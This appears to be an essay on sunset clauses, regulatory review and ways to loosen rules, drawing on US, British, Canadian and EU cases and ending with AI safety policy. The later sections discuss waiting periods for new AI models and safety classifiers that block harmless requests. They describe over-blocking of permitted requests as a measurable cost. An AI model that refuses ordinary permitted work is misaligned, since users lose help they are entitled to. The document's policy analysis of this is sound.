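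Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors after a sunset review in the early 1980s. In October 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose, and the state brought licensing back the next year.

The Patriot Act mostly gave the government powers instead of restricting a dangerous activity, but Congress passed it within weeks of the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, sometimes for only a few months.

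These votes did little to test whether the powers worked, because the government was secretly using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and a federal privacy board then found no investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. Legislators had a reason to vote differently only after the leak, and Congress ended bulk collection when the provisions again needed renewal in June 2015. It let the provisions lapse in March 2020.

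A sunset clause can also end a restriction that a majority wants to keep. The federal ban on assault weapons took effect in 1994 and was set to expire after ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal of the ban to another gun bill, but then rejected the bill, and the ban lapsed that September.

### Expiry dates for American energy rules

President Trump tried to apply sunset clauses on a much larger scale in April 2025 with an order titled *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*. It covers rules issued under a long list of laws, from the Atomic Energy Act to the Endangered Species Act. Existing rules would expire a year after each agency adopted its sunset rule, and new ones within five years. An agency could extend a rule any number of times, by up to five years each time, but only after inviting public comment and finding the extension justified.

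An agency with 1,000 existing rules would have to finish about 19 reviews a week in the first year to keep them all. So far the agencies have avoided this problem by choosing rules that few people would miss. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, chose 53 rules. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Final Rules to Sunset Certain Energy Regulations* (2025) reports that 17 of them concerned petitions under provisions that no longer existed, and another governed a transition that ended in 2005.

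FERC's sunset rule took effect on 5 December 2025, so the listed regulations were due to lapse a year later unless FERC extended them. FERC had removed one regulation from the list after an objection, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The Energy Department issued its version in May 2026, eight months after the order's deadline, and withdrew it in July, when an identical proposal was still pending. Critics had complained that the department's regulations could expire even if it never held the consultations it promised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also withdrew part of its sunset rule after an objection.

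A House bill introduced in February 2026 would require such expiry dates by law. LegiPlex's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy Act of 2026* (2026) warns that essential protections could lapse too early. This has not been a serious danger so far, because the agencies have mostly used the order to remove obsolete text. For the same reason, its results so far don't show whether expiry dates would remove a restriction that people still have to obey.

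### Agencies that review their own rules

A *retrospective review* is a study of an existing rule's costs and benefits, done to decide whether to keep, change or repeal it. If nobody finishes the review, the rule stays, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a change.

President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to plan regular reviews of their rules, and in 2012 to report on their progress. One early change exempted dairy farms from oil-spill rules, which had covered milk because it contains fat. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that this saved more than $140 million a year.

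Most changes were less useful. Agencies' reviews typically deal with paperwork and "squeaky-wheel" complaints about particular rules, according to Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, which cites Aldy's assessment of what agencies had done, *Learning from Experience* (2014). An agency that waits for complaints will overlook most forgone benefits.

Earlier reviews also often ended without changing a rule. In 2004 the White House budget office received 189 nominations of rules to reform, chose 76 as priorities and by January 2009 counted 69 as complete. Mercatus Center's *Perspectives on Retrospective Review and Analysis* found that many of these "reforms" had not changed a rule. Those included 16 reports, at least two of which recommended no change, and a reply to a petition. American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* adds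 that agencies face no consequences for skipping a legally required review.

According to *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, American governments have almost always asked agencies to review their own rules one at a time, concentrating on each rule's relevance and cost. An official who finds that a rule never worked may therefore be criticising a colleague or a boss. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warns in *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* that such reviews can become "pro forma compliance" without support from senior officials.

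Self-review can work, however. *Regulatory Policy*, a comparison of federal agencies, finds that the road-safety agency NHTSA regularly studies the effects of its own rules, while the EPA rarely does. NHTSA required a third, high-mounted brake light on new cars from the 1986 model year. Trials on taxis and company fleets had suggested that the light would prevent about half of the crashes in which a braking car is hit from behind. NHTSA's later study of police records found that it reduced rear-end crashes by only about 4% in the long term. NHTSA kept the rule because the lights were so cheap that they still paid for themselves.

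NHTSA can evaluate its rules more easily than most regulators can, because police record crashes and cars with and without a new feature share the same roads for years. The FDA had no such comparison when it tried to evaluate its clozapine programme.

### Repealing old rules to make room for new ones

Under a *regulatory budget*, an agency that wants a new rule must remove old ones. This puts the burden on anyone who wants to add a restriction, even if the existing rules have never been reviewed.

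British Columbia set out in 2001 to cut regulation by a third in three years. Officials counted more than 300,000 things that the province's rules required a person or business to do. Ministries then had to drop two requirements for each one they added. The count fell by more than a third by 2004, after which the province asked ministries to drop one for each one they added. Bentley Coffey and Patrick McLaughlin later estimated that the policy had raised annual growth by about one percentage point. But the same government cut income tax by about a quarter in 2001, so the effect of the regulatory policy is hard to isolate. The count also gave a duty to fill in one box the same weight as a ban on a dangerous chemical.

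From 2011, a British minister who wanted to impose £1 million of yearly costs on business had to save business £1 million elsewhere. The required saving rose to £2 million in 2013 and £3 million in 2016. An independent committee checked the figures, but the scheme left out some of the largest costs, including the higher minimum wage introduced in 2016.

It may also have made officials slow to act on a real danger. In 2013 a coroner who had investigated a fatal fire in a London tower block asked the government to review its fire-safety guidance. The review was still unfinished in June 2017, when a fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people. The public inquiry blamed many people, including manufacturers who misled their customers. But it also concluded in 2024 that deregulation had so dominated the responsible department's thinking that officials ignored or delayed matters affecting the safety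 of life.

In 2017, President Trump required US agencies to repeal two rules for each new one, and he announced that they had repealed 22 for each new one in the first year. The count included repeals of any size but only significant new rules. President Biden ended the policy in 2021, and Trump brought it back in January 2025, this time requiring ten repeals for each new rule.

A regulatory budget that counts only costs can make people worse off. Suppose a new rule costs $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of harm, and the agency must repeal old rules that also cost $100 million. The exchange gains $260 million if the old rules prevented $40 million of harm, but loses $50 million if they prevented $350 million. Both exchanges satisfy the budget equally, so it works only if the agency still has rules that cost more than the harm they prevent and knows which they are.

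### Whether crisis laws in finance should expire

Romano, who believes that financial crises produce a one-way ratchet in regulation, wants the resulting laws to expire. Under the plan, described in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Congress would state in the original law how to judge its success, and the law would expire after five or six years. A panel of independent experts would then assess how well the regulations had worked. By then, people should understand what caused the crisis, which legislators seldom do while it is happening.

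Romano (2024) reports that American financial crises are associated with new legislation, and that crisis laws differ significantly in regulatory impact from laws passed at other times. This supports the claim that crises tighten the rules, but it does not show that the resulting laws are too strict, since a crisis may reveal that the old ones were too weak.

Coffee objects that the finance industry already gets the rules weakened once the public stops paying attention. Even groups that usually represent investors may side with the banks, because limiting risk can reduce lending and employment. Coffee therefore calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan". If a crisis law expired automatically, the industry would only have to block its renewal.

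The voting rules make this objection persuasive. Repealing a law normally takes a majority of the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. With a sunset clause, the law's supporters need the same votes and signature to keep it. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 crash, would have expired in 2015 or 2016 under Romano's plan. In June 2017 the House passed a bill to undo much of it, but the Senate never did. If Dodd–Frank had needed renewal that year, the same House majority could have let it expire by not voting to renew it.

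Banks have won considerable relief from the law without a sunset clause. In 2014 Congress repealed a limit on derivatives trading by insured banks, and in 2018 it raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe slump, may have been the law's most useful provision, and notes that they were also cut back.

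Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion of assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review attributed the failure partly to the weaker standards and supervision that followed the 2018 law. Regulators soon proposed that large banks raise their capital by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said he would cut the increase to about 9%. Even a recent failure did not guarantee tighter rules, because the industry could lobby effectively against them.

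Much of Dodd–Frank survived, though, and by the early 2020s the largest banks held more than twice as much core capital, relative to their risks, as in early 2009. The rules weakened, as Coffee expected, but stayed stricter than before the crash. Neither fact makes a good case for automatic expiry. A compulsory outside review, followed by a guaranteed vote on its recommendations, would provide most of the hindsight Romano wants without letting one chamber end the law by refusing to act.

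### A chemical-safety rule that changes with the president

Even without a sunset clause or a formal review, a new government can also remove restrictions. In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The EPA responded by amending its national rule on preventing chemical accidents, and later administrations have kept changing it.

| Date | Change |
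|---|---|
| January 2017 | Obama's EPA requires outside audits after accidents, studies of safer technology, more public information and emergency drills |
| 2019 | Trump's EPA drops the first three but keeps the drills and coordination with emergency services |
| 2024 | Biden's EPA restores and expands the requirements |
| February 2026 | Trump's EPA proposes to reverse most of the 2024 changes |

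Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) describes the EPA's latest proposal as a near-complete reversal. The proposal covers 14 issues and was still not final in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The EPA wants to reduce the burden on companies and avoid duplicating workplace-safety rules, as AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) explains.

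In Insurance Journal's *Trump Regulatory Rollback Targets Safety Rules Prompted by Industrial Disasters* (2019), Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum defends the rollback, arguing that governments rush to regulate after a disaster and can later see that they went too far. Amit Narang of Public Citizen, a campaign group, thinks the administration is just singling out rules that followed major disasters.

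Regulators had little experience with the chemical rule's most disputed requirements to learn from. Companies had until 2021 to comply with those in the 2017 version, but Trump's EPA removed them in 2019. The 2024 version gave companies until May 2027 to comply with equivalent requirements. The outside audits and technology studies have therefore never been in force nationally long enough for anyone to measure what they cost or prevent. The EPA did learn in 2016 that federal investigators believed someone had started the West fire deliberately, but that does not make storing explosive chemicals any safer. Ammonium nitrate was not on the rule's list of dangerous substances, and neither the 2017 nor the 2024 version added it.

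The reversals seem to reflect election results more than learning. They may still stop a bad rule from lasting for decades, but companies have to prepare for requirements that may disappear, and those that wait for the next election do better than those that comply early.

The U.S. government came closer to learning from evidence when it revisited a rule on oil trains. After a derailment killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, American regulators required electronic brakes on some trains carrying oil. Congress then ordered tests and a new study of costs. A National Academies panel could not establish whether the brakes performed better in an emergency, and the Transportation Department withdrew the requirement in 2018. The review still had a serious flaw, because the department had left more than $100 million of benefits out of its calculations, the Associated Press found.

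### Europe's postponed AI rules

The European Union loosened the timetable of its AI Act before the main restrictions took effect. The act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants or decide who gets public services. These makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

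The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once the standards and other support were ready, and no later than those dates. Governments wanted more certainty. Ireland, for example, asked for fixed extensions, according to comments published by the Council of the EU (2026).

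A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it may arrive before the standards are ready. The EU set a date for replacing its airport liquids rule, but officials had to postpone the change because the scanners were not ready.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real, arguing that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Union has only gained time. Netlaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* (2026) notes that companies that prepared for the original dates may have to revise their plans. People rejected by flawed hiring systems also lose 16 months of protection, and few of them will know it. The delay produces no evidence on whether the duties are excessive.

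The same law added two new prohibitions. The Union therefore tightened the act in one place while delaying it in another.

The 2024 act also requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. But the conditions for removing a use from the high-risk list are stricter than those for adding one. The Commission can add a use within the listed fields if it is at least as risky as those already there. It can remove one only if the use no longer poses any significant risk and removal would not lower the overall level of protection. A use with large benefits and a small but still significant risk would not qualify for removal, so the Commission could find that a restriction does more harm than good and still leave it in place.

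### A waiting period for new AI models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a restriction that would end on a set date for each model. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies should slow down without stopping. Under the proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to improve future models for a fixed period. The aim is to stop AI systems from building ever better successors faster than people can check them.

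Under Amodei's plan, as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The company would not have to prove the model safe when the period ended, and anyone who wanted to hold it longer would need to persuade an agency. But the wait would start again with each new model, and the agency could "increase it substantially", while the quoted plan doesn't mention any power to shorten it. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, so a state could keep a longer wait after Congress had relaxed its own.

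Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the longer period Amodei recommends for everyone and points to pressure from investors. Lifland's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both estimates are middle values from very uncertain forecasts, and the two-month estimate rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it didn't, a company might avoid the wait by dividing a large advance into several small ones.

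Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level, and the waits would then total 84 days. Another concern is that strict limits would protect the largest companies from competition, since they can afford delays and evaluators more easily than small ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would spare most small companies.

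A fixed period also doesn't depend on what testers find. If they need 100 days to discover a fault, a 60-day wait ends too soon, and if they finish in 20, it wastes 40. Anthropic chose a more flexible design when it delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. But Anthropic makes that judgement itself, whereas outsiders can easily check whether a fixed period has passed.

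Congress has not enacted a waiting period. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in December 2026. Each would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models, and one would require approval before release, much as the FDA does for drugs.

### Designs for AI companies

AI companies could borrow parts of these schemes without waiting for a law. Most of the evidence for them comes from other fields.

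| Design | Where it has been tried | Status at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on emergency restrictions | American state and federal law, with mixed results | Proposed for classifiers; Anthropic is trying 14-day waits for new models |
| Published rates of both errors | Breast screening | Partly tried: Anthropic has published cuts in blocks and some tests of misses |
| Reviewers who did not impose the restriction | Clozapine tests and gene therapy trials | Tried for restrictions that may be too weak; proposed for those that may be too strict |

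An expiry date would suit a restriction that a company adds in a hurry, such as the classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5. The company could set a date at the outset for the classifier to revert to a narrower version unless somebody renewed the strict one. Reverting to a narrower restriction would be safer than losing all protection because a team missed the deadline. The company would have to start collecting evidence immediately, or renewal could become as automatic as most of the Patriot Act votes. Attackers could wait for a published date, so the company might have to disclose it only to outside reviewers.

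Breast-screening programmes report both how many cancers they find and how many women they recall for further tests. An AI company could publish both how many harmless requests it blocks and how many dangerous ones it misses. Publishing only one figure would bring one-sided pressure, either from critics who see the misses and want a wider safety margin or from customers who see the blocked harmless requests and want a narrower one.

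The two rates need different methods. People can read a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests, and if 970 are harmless, the true share is probably between 96% and 98%. Misses are too rare to measure this way. If 10 in 10 million allowed requests are dangerous, someone would have to read about a million to find one. The company must instead test the classifier with dangerous requests of its own. Even if the classifier catches all of them in a test of 300, it could still be missing up to 1% of similar requests, and real attackers may try something the testers did not think of.

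Outside reviewers have a better record of helping to loosen restrictions than agencies reviewing themselves. They helped with clozapine and gene therapy, although the FDA overruled its advisers in 1997. AI companies are now allowing more outside review. Anthropic has given the non-profit METR access to assess its models and safety practices, and Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

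Amodei's plan asks such evaluators to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. They will therefore look for restrictions that are too loose and have no particular reason to look for ones that are too strict. A company could ask the same people to examine a sample of blocked requests and recommend which blocks to remove. The company would need to publish the recommendations and explain any it rejected, since the evaluators, like officials, could still fear blame for the next incident.
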